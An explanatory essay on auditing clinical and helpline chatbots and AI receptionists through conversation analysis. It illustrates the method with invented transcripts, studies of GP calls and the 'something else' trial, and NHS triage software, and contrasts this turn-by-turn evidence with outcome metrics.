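# Auditing clinical and helpline chatbots by transcribing real conversations turn by turn

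## How conversation analysis works and what outcome measures record

Conversation analysis is the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk to find how people produce and understand actions such as asking a question, answering it and ending a conversation. A turn is one speaker's talk before another takes over. A small group of sociologists in California developed the method in the 1960s, working largely from tapes of telephone calls. Researchers have since used it to study talk in courtrooms, classrooms and news studios, and healthcare is perhaps its largest application.

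Health services and helplines have begun to hand some of their calls and messages to conversational agents, programs that hold a spoken or written conversation with a person. Some agents follow a script, while others use a language model, an AI system trained on text, to compose their own wording. The services judge both kinds mostly by outcome metrics, which are figures for a whole encounter or service, such as completion rate, cost, satisfaction, or the accuracy of triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it). A conversation analyst studies the same calls turn by turn, asking how one side treated what the other had just said. The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same call.

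### From a suicide prevention centre to a notation

Harvey Sacks, whose lectures founded conversation analysis, first trained as a lawyer. In the introduction to Sacks's *Lectures on Conversation, Volume 1* (1992), his collaborator Emanuel Schegloff describes Sacks and some fellow students arguing over whether a landowner could claim damages for an aeroplane passing over his property. They tested the rule by lowering the plane to 2,000 feet, then 1,000, then 250. Nobody objected to 250 feet, but when someone proposed 5, the others rejected the example as unreasonable. Sacks wanted to understand the unstated common sense behind that distinction. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who was studying this sort of everyday reasoning under the name ethnomethodology, brought Sacks to Los Angeles in 1963, and both spent the next academic year as Fellows at the Center for the Scientific Study of Suicide.

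Sacks had access to recorded calls between callers and the human staff of the Suicide Prevention Center. The UK's Association for Qualitative Research notes in an introduction to the method (AQR (2009)) that the calls would have taken place whether or not anyone was studying them, and that Sacks could replay them as often as he liked. He did not ask callers afterwards what they had thought of the service, as a satisfaction survey would.

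The key idea of Sacks's first lecture came from one call. The staff member gave his name, which normally obliges a caller to give his own. This caller instead said he couldn't hear, and by the time the staff member had dealt with that, the moment for the caller to give his name had passed. Drew (2002), in *Out of context*, calls the insight "close to a Newtonian moment". A service log would list the caller only as anonymous, whereas the recording shows how he avoided giving his name.

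Schegloff studied police telephone calls recorded after a disaster. In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), he proposed that whoever answers the phone speaks first, and the rule held in all but one of roughly 500 calls. A student who had been getting obscene calls inadvertently provided further support when she began picking up the phone without speaking. Her friends were irritated, and the obscene caller stayed silent as long as she did.

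Schegloff's rule that the person who answers the phone speaks first had one exception in his collection of calls. The police had called the Red Cross, someone picked up, and after a second of silence the policeman said hello first. Schegloff went back over the whole collection instead of dismissing the call as an anomaly, and replaced his rule with the more general one that a ringing phone is a summons, like calling out someone's name, and a summons requires an answer. The person who picks up normally answers by speaking. If they don't, the caller summons them again, as the policeman did by saying hello.

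Gail Jefferson, who transcribed almost all of Sacks's lectures, devised the notation that the field still uses. Clift, Kendrick and colleagues argue in *Jeffersonian Transcription Conventions* (2024) that nobody could have discovered how turn-taking works without first transcribing the silences. Jefferson professed to find transcription a dull subject, writing "You might as well talk about typewriting" in her *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction* (2004).

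### Turn-taking, repair, openings and closings

Listeners can usually hear where a turn might be finished and someone else could start to speak. Analysts call this a point of possible completion. Silence there matters more than silence in the middle of a phrase. Clift and colleagues print a transcript of a call in which the caller says his car has stalled and, after two tenths of a second of silence, adds where he is. The other person could have spoken during that gap, perhaps to offer help, but didn't.

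Repair is how speakers deal with trouble in hearing, speaking or understanding, for example by repeating or rephrasing. Speakers often repair their own talk, breaking off one word and substituting another. Listeners can also prompt a repair. In one example that Clift and colleagues collect, a mother tells her six-year-old to cut something up at a meal, he says "Hm?", and she says it again with hard, distinct consonants. By repeating the words clearly rather than explaining them, she treats his "Hm?" as a sign that he had trouble hearing her.

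An opening is the first few turns of a conversation, which establish who is speaking and why. *The routine as achievement* (Schegloff, 1986) draws on about 450 telephone openings and distinguishes four exchanges that usually run in order: summons and answer, identification, greeting, and "how are you". Callers normally give their reason for ringing after all four. But either side can jump ahead at almost any point, and the earlier callers give their reason, the more urgent they present it to be. A patient who has to listen to a recorded welcome first cannot show urgency this way.

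A closing is the last turns of a conversation, in which both sides agree that they have nothing more to discuss. People rarely just stop talking. One of them says "okay" or mentions having to go, and the other can then agree or bring up something else. This opportunity matters in a clinical call because the caller may mention a worry only at the end.

### From recording to finding

*Systematically reviewing and synthesizing evidence from conversation analytic and related discursive research* (Parry and Land, 2013) describes how a conversation analytic study in healthcare usually proceeds. Researchers record encounters as unobtrusively as they can and listen to the recordings many times. They collect every instance of one phenomenon, such as patients resisting a proposed treatment, and transcribe the episodes in detail. Then they describe what typically happens, in what order and in what words,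 and what happens in the atypical cases. The transcript is only a working aid, which analysts keep correcting against the recording because the recording remains the data.

Analysts avoid reading arbitrary meanings into a pause mainly by using next-turn evidence, which is what a reply shows about how its speaker understood the previous turn. AQR gives the example of someone who says "why don't you come and see me sometime". A reply of "yes" shows that the second speaker heard an invitation, while an apology for having been so busy shows that they heard a complaint. The analyst doesn't have to guess what the first speaker privately meant, because the reply commits the second speaker to an interpretation, which the first speaker can correct in the next turn.

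One such reply is not enough to support a claim about a general practice. *Conversation Analysis*, a primer for medical researchers from the US National Institutes of Health, uses the example of the claim that "any" makes a doctor's question favour the answer no. If so, doctors should often use the word where no is the likely or welcome answer, as when a doctor taking a history asks about "any other medical problems" and then about heart and lung disease. If they used it just as often where they expected a yes, the claim would be wrong.

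Conversation analysis suits questions about how people behave but, as AQR concedes, is no good for finding out what they think or feel. Transcription is also slow. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023), which applies the method itself, reports that one team building an animated conversational agent considered it in 2000 and 2001 but dropped it as too "low level".

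Analysing individual turns is useful to an auditor. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of people talking to voice agents, analyses how a user treats an agent's turn, for instance as a question or a greeting, regardless of the algorithm that produced it. If some property of the software affects the conversation, the effect has to appear somewhere in the talk. An auditor who has the recordings but no access to the vendor's code can therefore still find where a call went wrong, but can't determine from the recordings why the software behaved as it did.

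### One exchange, written twice

In this invented exchange, an automated agent has phoned a patient who recently left hospital. An ordinary transcript of part of the call looks like this.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Have you had any pain in your chest since yesterday? |
| 2 | Patient | Not really. |
| 3 | Agent | Thank you. Are you taking your tablets? |
| 4 | Patient | Well, the white ones. |
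| 5 | Agent | I'm sorry, I didn't catch that. Are you taking your tablets? |
| 6 | Patient | Yes. |

This exchange looks acceptable, since the patient has no chest pain worth mentioning and is taking the tablets, and the agent had to repeat one question. Here are the same six invented turns in a Jeffersonian transcript, which marks timed pauses, overlap, stress, stretched sounds and intonation as well as words. It has ten lines because a silence gets its own line when it follows a point where the speaker could have finished their turn.

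| Line | Speaker | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | `Have you had any pain in your chest since yesterday?` |
| 2 | | `(1.2)` |
| 3 | Patient | `No:t really, [.hhh` |
| 4 | Agent | `[Thank you. Are you taking your tablets?` |
| 5 | | `(0.8)` |
| 6 | Patient | `We:ll I- (0.4) °the white ones.°` |
| 7 | | `(2.0)` |
| 8 | Agent | `I'm sorry, I didn't catch that.=Are you taking your tablets?` |
| 9 | | `(.)` |
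| 10 | Patient | `YES.` |

Numbers in round brackets give silences in seconds, and a dot in brackets is a gap too short to measure. Analysts traditionally time silences by ear, counting "Mississippi one, Mississippi two" at the speed of the surrounding talk. Line 2 shows that the patient, who could have said no at once, took more than a second to say something weaker. The colon in line 3 marks a stretched sound. The comma marks a slightly rising intonation that suggests more to come, not a grammatical break. Similarly, a full stop marks a fall in intonation and a question mark a rise. An audible in-breath, written `.hhh`, follows the comma. The full stop after "Not really" in the ordinary transcript was therefore wrong, because the patient was about to go on.

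The square brackets mark where an overlap starts, and here the agent's "Thank you" overlaps that breath. The words themselves are harmless, and Drew observes that doctors commonly receive a patient's answer with an equally neutral "Right". But NIH distinguishes acknowledgements that invite a patient to continue, such as "mm hm", from those that prepare to move on, and "Thank you" followed by a new question plainly moves on. The patient may have had nothing to add about the chest pain, but if they did, the agent moved on at line 4 before they could say it.

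The hyphen in line 6 marks a word cut off. The patient started one sentence and replaced it with something else, and the ordinary transcript omits this false start. Degree signs enclose quieter talk. The equals sign in line 8 means that the agent repeats the question without a gap after the apology, so the patient has no room to ask what the agent failed to catch. Capitals in line 10 mark a louder voice. The patient's reply is both louder and shorter, which is next-turn evidence that the patient treats the problem as one of hearing. "The white ones" had implied that there were other tablets, but nobody finds out about them.

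### What the outcome metrics record

Suppose the same invented service rings 1,000 patients and 900 of the calls reach the last question. Clinicians later check all 900 patients and find that 50 needed attention. The agent had flagged 40 of those 50, along with 85 of the other 850. Of the 300 patients who filled in a survey, 270 were satisfied. The whole exercise cost £4,500.

| Metric | Definition | In the example | What it leaves out by construction |
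|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Calls that reach the end, divided by calls made | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | What happened on the way, and why 100 calls stopped |
| Sensitivity | Share of the patients needing attention whom the agent flagged | 40 of 50, or 80% | The turn at which the agent missed the other 10 |
| Specificity | Share of the patients needing nothing whom the agent left unflagged | 765 of 850, or 90% | Whether those patients got to say what they wanted |
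| Satisfaction | Satisfied patients, divided by those who answered the survey | 270 of 300, or 90% | Everyone who did not answer, and whatever the patients failed to notice |
| Cost per completed call | Total cost, divided by completed calls | £5 | Staff time spent on the 85 false alarms, and the patients' own time |

The call about the white tablets counts as complete, with two usable answers. If the patient turns out to be well, the call raises the specificity figure, however badly lines 3 and 4 went. If the patient needed attention, it counts among the ten misses. The sensitivity figure doesn't show whether the agent asked a poor question or talked over a good answer, and a service would have to fix those faults differently.

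Sensitivity also depends on which patients are counted. If 10 of the 100 patients who never finished the call also needed attention, sensitivity among everyone the service rang is 40 out of 60, or 67%, even though the calls are the same. Satisfaction ratings also depend on memory, and AQR notes that people remember only parts of conversations and tend to slant what they recall.

A dozen transcripts, however detailed, cannot show whether an agent catches 80% or 60% of the patients who need help, and an auditor who picks the dozen worst calls can make any service look terrible.

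### What turns a study into an audit

Conversation analysts describe practices. They don't, as a rule, give marks. An auditor has to, and for that needs a standard from somewhere.

The easiest standard to find is the protocol, the script or clinical guideline that the agent is supposed to follow. An auditor can check whether the agent asked each question in the approved words and acted on the answers. But the invented call would probably pass, because the agent asks both questions and few protocols cover starting to speak during an in-breath.

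Calls in which people do the same job make a better comparison, since nurses and receptionists interrupt and mishear too. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) compares a voice agent with remote sighted assistance in this way, where a sighted person helps a blind person from a distance. Human calls are not always good, though, and imitating them can be the wrong goal. One study covered in *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024), the main review of the field, suggested that some telephone agents should sound more like robots, because callers would expect less of them and the calls would run more smoothly. An auditor also needs recordings of human calls and the consent of the people on them.

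Auditors can also use the patient's own signs of trouble as a standard, such as a repeated answer, a raised voice, a long silence or a hang-up. This standard is the closest to conversation analysis itself, which tests every interpretation against what the participants do next. It also means the auditor doesn't have to decide what should have bothered the patient. But it has a serious defect in medicine, because a patient who receives bad advice and thanks the agent for it shows no sign of trouble. A safety audit can't rely on this standard alone and probably needs to use the protocol as well.

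### How much work of this kind exists on AI

Mlynář and colleagues searched for studies of AI that used conversation analysis or ethnomethodology, and found 53, published between 1994 and 2022. Of these, 27 were about robots, 13 about voice interfaces, nine about on-screen virtual agents and two about written chatbots, although written chatbots have existed for decades. Only 11 of the 53 studies used recordings of interactions that would have happened without the researchers. In the rest, researchers recruited participants into laboratories or set up the encounters in some other way.

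Five studies used real telephone calls, none of them from a health service. One studied a customer line, one a call centre, one a telephone survey about voting, and two a program called Lenny. Lenny wastes the time of telemarketers and scam callers by playing them recorded lines, largely by seeming hard of hearing, and keeps them talking for just under ten minutes on average. Although Lenny understands nothing, it would score very highly at a service that judged its agents by how long people stayed on the line.

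Only two or three of the 53 include clinical questioning. The closest cases are a talking head that questioned patients in a memory clinic and a robot that interviewed people over 70 about their health. The robot interviews were recorded as part of an experimental trial.

The collection does cover miscommunication and repair well. They were the main topic of 14 studies, compared with six on openings and closings, and only two papers looked at how people end a conversation with a machine. Several studies found that users tend to assume the machine has not heard them, even when it gives no reason for the failure. When voice interface users ran into complicated trouble, they tended to prioritize getting the conversation moving again over clearing up the misunderstanding. The loud "yes" in the invented call follows that pattern, and in a health call it would leave a false entry in the record.

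The reviewers ran their last search on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their collection contains almost nothing about agents that run on language models. They expected studies of these agents to follow soon. In the summer of 2025, 40 researchers met in Cardiff and online for a workshop on what conversation analysis could contribute to work on language models. Albert, in *First Pair Prompt*, describes the workshop as possibly the first of three.

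## Consultations and reception calls in general practice

Two studies of primary care, the everyday medicine that family doctors provide, largely answer the objection that conversation analysts publish whichever extracts suit their argument. In one, researchers changed a single word in a doctor's question and measured the effect. In the other, researchers counted how often callers had to push for help in hundreds of calls to doctors' surgeries. Both studies are about real patients talking to human doctors and receptionists. Some English surgeries have since handed their reception calls to AI systems, and an auditor could code those calls in much the same way.

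### "Something else" and "anything else"

Patients often go to the doctor with more than one problem in mind. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a short summary of the trial described below, reports that about 40% of patients visiting for an acute illness do so. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports an average of three concerns per visit in primary care generally, of which the doctor's opening question often brings out only one.

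Conversation analysts had a reason to doubt the advice in medical interviewing textbooks that doctors ask "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit ..." The word "any" tilts a question towards no because it belongs mainly in negative sentences (people say "I haven't got any" but not "I've got any"), whereas "some" tilts it towards yes. NIH points out that a patient who hears "Anything else?" near the end of a fifteen-minute visit may conclude that the doctor would prefer a no.

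Heritage, Robinson and colleagues tested the two words in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007). They recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a midsized Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with an acute condition. Each patient listed their concerns in a survey before the visit. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, then watched a training video and saw about seven more. In those later visits, the doctor was to ask either the "anything else" question or the same question with "something else", straight after the patient had presented the main problem. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of the two wordings. They filmed the visits and counted a concern as unmet if the patient had listed it but it was not addressed during the visit.

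In the usual visits, 37% of patients with more than one concern left with a nontrivial concern unmet. Among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes when asked about "something else", compared with 53% when asked about "anything else". The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns without making visits longer.

The 78% comes from an odds ratio of 0.154. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 37% chance of an unmet concern means odds of 37 to 63, or 0.59. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.154 gives odds of 0.09, which is a chance of about 8%. Going from 37% to 8% is a fall of 78%.

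Heritage and colleagues couldn't distinguish "anything else" from usual practice (p = 0.122), but that doesn't show it has no effect. With twenty doctors and seven visits each, the trial had about 70 visits per question. If 40% of those patients had more than one concern, each of the percentages above is based on around 30 people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The difference in how many patients said yes is large enough that I would not expect a bigger trial to reverse it.

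The patients had also just written down their concerns, which probably made them more ready to answer. Neither question led patients to raise more concerns that they hadn't listed. A patient who has not filled in a form may have less to say, however the doctor words the question.

Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How Patients Understand Physicians' Solicitations of Additional Concerns*, later analysed 144 filmed visits to 20 family doctors and showed that patients hear questions of this kind as asking about new problems. Someone who has come about a cough and also wants to discuss their long-standing high blood pressure may therefore say no, because a doctor has already diagnosed it. This affects much of the care of chronic illness, and replacing "any" with "some" doesn't fix it.

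### Callers who have to push

The second study, *Patient burden during appointment-making telephone calls to GP practices* (Sikveland, Stokoe and Symonds, 2016), examined patients' calls to three surgeries run by general practitioners (GPs), the British term for family doctors. The surgeries had recorded the calls for training. According to Loughborough University's *New research sheds light on the real experience of calling the GP* (2016), the team analysed 447 of them.

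Sikveland and colleagues use "patient burden" for the trouble that callers visibly have in pursuing a service. It arises at two points in a call. The first is after a refusal, when a caller has asked for an appointment and the receptionist says only that the surgery is fully booked, so the caller has to think of what else to ask for. More effective receptionists offered an alternative at once. The second is when the receptionist starts to end the call without summarising what will happen next, so the caller has to keep the call going to find out.

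The researchers first identified these patterns in the recordings, then turned them into fixed questions that a coder could answer about every call.

| Question about the call | Comparison of the three surgeries | P value |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal, does the receptionist offer an alternative or a later step? | Less often at surgery 2 | 0.007 |
| Who moves the request forward after the receptionist's first response? | The receptionist, more often at surgery 3 | < 0.001 |
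| Does the receptionist restate the arrangements? | More often at surgery 3 | 0.003 |
| Does the caller respond with silence or with trouble accepting or understanding? | No significant difference | 0.32 |
| Does the caller have to repeat any information? | No significant difference | 0.28 |
| Is there patient burden in the call? | Most at surgery 2, least at surgery 3 | < 0.001 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the surgeries were alike. The counts are reliable only if coders agree. The agreement score was 0.78 for patient burden, where 1 is perfect, and 0.69 for how the caller treated the receptionist's response, which takes more interpretation.

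The surgeries differed clearly in what their receptionists did. Callers' immediate reactions to the first response did not differ significantly, even though callers to surgery 2 had to push more to get help. An auditor who counted only silences and signs of trouble at that point would have had no good grounds for ranking the surgeries. People are used to pushing a bit when they ring the doctor, and many probably do it without sounding annoyed.

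The team then compared burden with each surgery's scores in the GP Patient Survey, a national survey independent of the study. Loughborough University reports that more burden was strongly associated with less satisfaction. That is what one would expect if burden matters to patients, but the comparison has only three data points, one per surgery. Three surgeries can be ranked in six orders, so even if burden and satisfaction were unrelated, the two rankings would be exact opposites one time in six. The small P values in the table don't resolve this, because they come from comparing hundreds of calls and don't show how surgeries in general behave.

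A shortage of appointments could also explain both the burden and the lower satisfaction. It makes a surgery refuse more callers, which creates more occasions for burden, and it leaves patients less satisfied however well the receptionists talk. The people who answered the survey also weren't necessarily the people on the recordings.

The study shows that receptionists doing the same job differ in how much work they leave to callers, and that coders can measure the difference fairly reliably. It can't show whether this burden lowers satisfaction or how common it is across England. To test the effect on satisfaction, researchers would have to train receptionists at a random half of a few dozen surgeries and see whether satisfaction scores changed. The design would be the same as in the "something else" trial, but with surgeries randomised instead of doctors.

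### How far counting answers the objection

Both studies began with close reading of individual cases, which the sceptic distrusts. The researchers then defined what they had found strictly enough for someone else to recognise it, and counted how often it did and didn't occur, so readers know how common each extract's category is. In the 2007 trial the researchers also changed the wording themselves, so the result can't be explained by doctors who say "something" simply being better listeners.

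Consultations about antibiotics provide similar evidence, as NIH describes. When parents suggest a diagnosis instead of just describing the child's symptoms, doctors often believe they want antibiotics, and prescribe them inappropriately more often. Parents resist more when the doctor explicitly rules out antibiotics, and less when the doctor comments reassuringly on the findings during the examination. These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned parents to suggest a diagnosis, but they connect details of wording to a decision with medical consequences.

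The objection still partly holds, because researchers choose what to count, and the Loughborough team identified the signs of burden in the same calls in which they then counted them. A definition fitted to one set of calls may work less well on the next, so calls from new surgeries would be a better test. Coding also discards detail. A coder who enters "silence" after a refusal doesn't record whether it lasted half a second or three seconds, which is why NIH advises researchers to keep the individual cases available.

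The practical lesson for auditors is to draw calls at random and code every call in the sample. The Loughborough study averaged about 150 calls per surgery. In a random sample of that size, a burden rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a good service from a poor one, but not to detect a small improvement after a software update. Coding 150 calls is also manageable, because a coder who knows what to look for doesn't need a full Jeffersonian transcript of each one.

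### AI receptionists

*English general practice in a period of change* cites the GP Patient Survey, in which the share of people who found it easy to get through to their surgery by phone fell from 81% in 2012 to 50% in 2023. An AI receptionist can answer many callers at once, so nobody has to queue.

One such system is EMMA (Enhanced Medical Management Assistant), from the start-up QuantumLoopAI. NDTV reports that it answers calls for around one million patients, while QuantumLoopAI claims over two million. The company also says EMMA triages patients safely, but it did not triage them at Gordon House, a surgery in west London. *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the journalist Cellan-Jones's account of his own surgery, explains that EMMA asked the questions on the surgery's online form and recorded the answers, which receptionists then read before ringing patients back.

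Gordon House was receiving 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of the six receptionists it had recently recruited. Before adopting EMMA, the surgery set up a trial phone number and talked to other practices that were happy with the system. At first EMMA ended the 8 am rush, when 25 people would ring at once. But it transcribed the name Peter as "Pizza", and if a patient asked for medication, it didn't ask which one, so a receptionist had to ring back. More and more callers told EMMA that they didn't want to speak to it, and they learned how to force a transfer to a person. The queues built up again, some people started turning up at the door instead, and the surgery gave notice on the contract.

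Reports from elsewhere are mixed. Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery* reports that doctors at a practice in North Lincolnshire said EMMA had made them more efficient and that most patients heard back within hours, but some patients complained that EMMA got their dates of birth wrong. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) covers complaints from Rotherham collected by the local branch of Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views of health services. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) found that such systems suit some patients very well and have made things worse for others. Patients who struggle can ask to go on a list so that a person always takes their calls, but hardly anyone knows the list exists.

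Suppliers publish a different kind of evidence. QuantumLoopAI advertises on a government marketplace that EMMA answers 100% of calls instantly. Auxilis, a rival, reports that its agent Jackie handled 81% of one surgery's calls over eight weeks and completed 91.1% of those without help from staff, which means Jackie dealt fully with about 74% of all calls. The surgery got back 51 hours of reception time, or a little over six hours a week. These figures are useful, but as with any completion rate, a caller who had to ask four times counts the same as one who asked once.

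NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) warns practices that using these products may breach their contracts, because a practice that diverts its calls to another company may lose track of how many it receives and fail to supply the eight telephone metrics that the NHS collects. It advises practices to look for 99.9% uptime in core hours, which allows about three minutes of failure a week, to carry out a clinical safety assessment, and to keep other routes open for patients who may struggle with automation, such as those with disabilities or language barriers. Pulse's *GPs told to ensure they are not breaching contract* prints the advice in full. A reader commented below the article that DCB0129, one of the two safety standards the advice names, is for vendors, and that practices have to meet DCB0160.

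The advice doesn't cover the conversation itself. A system could meet every point in the advice and still refuse callers without offering an alternative. I think this is a serious gap, since practices are asked to do their own assurance without being told what to listen for.

University of Surrey researchers Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) looked more closely at wording in *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*. The chatbot, Asa, uses generative AI to invite patients to cervical screening and book their appointments over WhatsApp. The researchers interviewed seven patients at the surgery trialling it and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. According to the university's summary, *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026), some patients called Asa friendly and "not forceful", and several found it easier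 to tell a chatbot with a woman's name than a male receptionist that they had to cancel because of a period. Others found "Let's book you in" aggressive and disliked getting a reminder within 24 hours. An invitation to chat to Asa "as if I am a real person" made many suspicious.

Interviews can reveal a suspicion that a patient would never type into the chat, but they don't show whether "Let's book you in" puts anyone off booking. Asa's developers could test this by sending half the patients that phrase and the other half a question, then comparing how many book. The study is not fully independent, because two of its three researchers, Dippold and Mold, helped design Asa's language.

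### Coding an invented booking call

The coding questions from the three surgeries show who did the work in a call, which supplier figures and patients' recollections don't. The questions apply to an AI receptionist with little change. In this invented call, the agent can see the appointment book and make bookings.

| Line | Speaker | Talk | What a coder would note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Hello, how can I help? | |
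| 2 | Patient | I'd like to see Dr Shah about my knee, please. | Request |
| 3 | Agent | Dr Shah has no appointments this week. | Refusal, no alternative |
| 4 | | (1.6) | Caller silent |
| 5 | Patient | Right. Could anybody else see me? | Caller moves the request forward |
| 6 | Agent | Yes. The physiotherapist is free on Thursday at 9.40. | |
| 7 | Patient | I'm at work then. Is there anything later? | Caller moves the request forward |
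| 8 | Agent | Yes. There is a slot at 3.20. | |
| 9 | Patient | I'll have that one, then. | |
| 10 | Agent | I have booked that for you. Thank you for calling. | Starts to close, arrangements not restated |
| 11 | Patient | Sorry, do I come in, or does she ring me? | Caller holds the call open |
| 12 | Agent | You come to the surgery. Goodbye. | |

A supplier would count the call as a success, because the agent answered at once, understood every word and booked an appointment without using staff time. But a coder would record patient burden at both of the places that Sikveland and colleagues identified. The agent had the physiotherapist's two free slots at line 3 but gave them out one at a time, and only when the patient asked. At line 10 it left out the one detail whose omission could have led to a missed appointment.

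Both faults are easy to fix. The agent could offer both slots in the same turn as the refusal, and repeat the day, time and place before saying thank you. It might also ask after line 2 whether there is something else the patient wants help with. The result supporting that question comes from doctors' consultations and may not hold for a booking line, but a surgery could test it on its own calls.

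The coding sheet would need some additions for machines. Having to repeat information to human receptionists was a minor matter that didn't distinguish the surgeries, but it could be the main source of burden with an agent that mistakes "Peter" for "Pizza". An auditor should check whether this burden is greater for callers with particular accents. The sheet also needs a code for requests to speak to a human and a count of how many times the caller has to ask.

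An agent like the one at Gordon House is harder to audit. It only took messages, so it had no appointments to refuse, and a call in which a patient said "I need medication" and hung up would contain no burden under the original definition. But a receptionist then had to ring back and ask which medication. To capture that extra work, an auditor would have to follow the patient's request from the first call through to the prescription, including any later calls from staff. The recordings would still miss patients who gave up on the phone and walked to the surgery, so somebody would have to count them at the front desk.

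## Telephone triage software read aloud by call handlers

People in England who ring NHS 111 for urgent medical advice usually speak first to a call handler with no clinical qualification. A program on the handler's screen supplies the questions and works out from the answers what the caller should do. Callers are in effect using a scripted triage tool, but through a person who understands ordinary speech, so poor speech recognition can't be the reason when a call goes wrong. This makes the calls useful for judging automated agents.

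Almost all the evidence here comes from real patients and relatives talking to human handlers, nurses or doctors. The exception is a simulation in which AI systems play both parts.

### How NHS Pathways reaches a recommendation

NHS Pathways is decision-support software that has been in use since 2005. NHS England (2026) told a coroner in an April letter that the software is used for over 2.5 million assessments a month. All NHS 111 services and more than half of the 999 emergency lines use it. Other ambulance services use a rival product, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS).

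The handler starts from a symptom group, such as chest pain or headache. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the questions continue until the handler reaches a symptom that the answers can't safely rule out. The program then assigns a level of care and issues a "disposition", which specifies a type of service and how soon the caller should receive it. Questions about life-threatening symptoms come first, so an early "yes" can result in an ambulance, and each "no" moves the call towards less urgent care.

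Because of this order, wrongly coding a "yes" ends the questions early and makes the recommendation too urgent, while wrongly coding a "no" takes the caller on to questions meant for people who are less ill. The handler may also never reach later questions. Muluembet Yohanes died in February 2025 after pituitary surgery, and the coroner objected that nothing prompted handlers to ask about hospital discharge advice (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Muluembet Yohanes*). NHS England (2026) replied in August that some pathways do ask about operations in the last seven days, but that a call can reach its outcome before the handler gets to that question. It declined to add neurosurgery to the notes that help handlers choose a pathway, because no tool could list every procedure. It is instead reviewing how it trains handlers to use a separate route for patients who left hospital with instructions.

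### Before the assessment starts

Morgan and Muskett's conversation analysis of NHS 111 calls divides them into four phases: taking the caller's details, establishing the reason for the call, completing the Pathways assessment and agreeing the outcome. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*, a review of 62 studies by Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2024), reports that the analysis covered 40 recordings. Morgan and Muskett found misalignment in all four phases, meaning that the caller and handler were trying to do different things at the same point in the call. They thought it most likely to cause harm by distorting the assessment or by leaving the caller with the wrong advice. Forty calls can't establish how often that happens, but studies of similar calls show how it could happen in each phase.

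In the first phase of a call, the handler is trying to get details while the caller is trying to get help. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 emergency calls about patients who were alive when the call began but had a cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. The calls went to an ambulance service in south-west England, where handlers had to ask whether the patient was breathing and awake before they took the address. In half the calls, the caller gave the reason for ringing while the handler was still asking these questions.

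One handler asked whether a woman was breathing normally. After 0.6 seconds the caller said "yes well" and began to explain that the woman had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet, but the handler cut in to ask if she was awake. "Well" at the start of an answer often means that the answer isn't straightforward. The handler treated this one as a plain yes, and the script might not return to breathing later. The call got a Category 2 response, the second most urgent. In another call, the caller made several false starts before saying that the patient was breathing, and the handler noticed and checked by asking "he's breathing?"

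Kirby and colleagues show how a warning can get lost in the clash over what to talk about first at the start of a call, but they don't show that this delays ambulances or explains which patients got a lower priority. They found the clash in 53% of the calls that initially got the most urgent category and 47% of those that didn't, and they found no other difference between the two groups in how people talked. They had also picked some of the calls because triage might have gone badly.

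The second phase, establishing the reason for the call, determines which questions the caller will hear. Booker, Shaw and colleagues, in *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, describe a parent who rang 999 about a daughter with Down's syndrome. The daughter had collapsed in the kitchen, her eyes had glazed over and she couldn't put weight on one leg. She had a sprained ankle. The parent sensibly answered "tell me exactly what's happened" by describing events in order, but from that account the handler could have followed the protocol for fainting, for injuries or for a generally sick person.

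### One question worked through

Booker and colleagues studied 48 emergency calls to an ambulance service that uses MPDS. Booker, a primary care clinician, spent 180 hours with ambulance crews and recruited patients who had received an ambulance but could probably have been looked after in primary care. The team then obtained recordings of the calls and transcribed them in detail.

One man rang about a woman with a flare-up of chronic pain. The script required the handler to ask whether she had fainted or nearly fainted.

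| Step | The talk | What the handler could code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The handler asks "did she faint or nearly faint?" The man says "not to my knowledge", because she has only just come to his house. | Nothing, because he doesn't know |
| 2 | The handler tells him to ask her. She says she has been feeling really weak and dizzy, and he passes this on. | Nothing, because she has chosen neither option |
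| 3 | The handler says she just has to confirm whether she fainted or nearly fainted. He says no. | No |
| 4 | After 2.4 seconds of silence, he adds that she has been close. | The "no" is now doubtful |
| 5 | The handler asks only whether she has nearly fainted. He says "well yes", then "yes" again. | Yes, and the handler arranges an ambulance |

The wording causes some of the trouble. "Did she faint or nearly faint?" could be a yes/no question about whether either happened, or a request to choose between them. Someone who hears a choice can't easily reject both options. The handler avoided this problem by dropping one option, but the new question also made "yes" the easier answer.

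The other problem is that the man couldn't know the answer. The patient described her condition only once, as weak and dizzy, but the codeable answer went from nothing to "no" to "yes". The computer record would look the same if she had grabbed a table to stop herself falling.

Sometimes a caller's lack of knowledge causes no visible trouble. In another of the 48 calls, a carer didn't know how far a woman had fallen or why. When the handler asked about serious bleeding, the carer said "not that I'm aware of". Asked whether the woman was completely awake, the carer paused for a second and said "it would appear so". A handler can quickly code those answers as no and yes, but the record then doesn't show that the carer was guessing.

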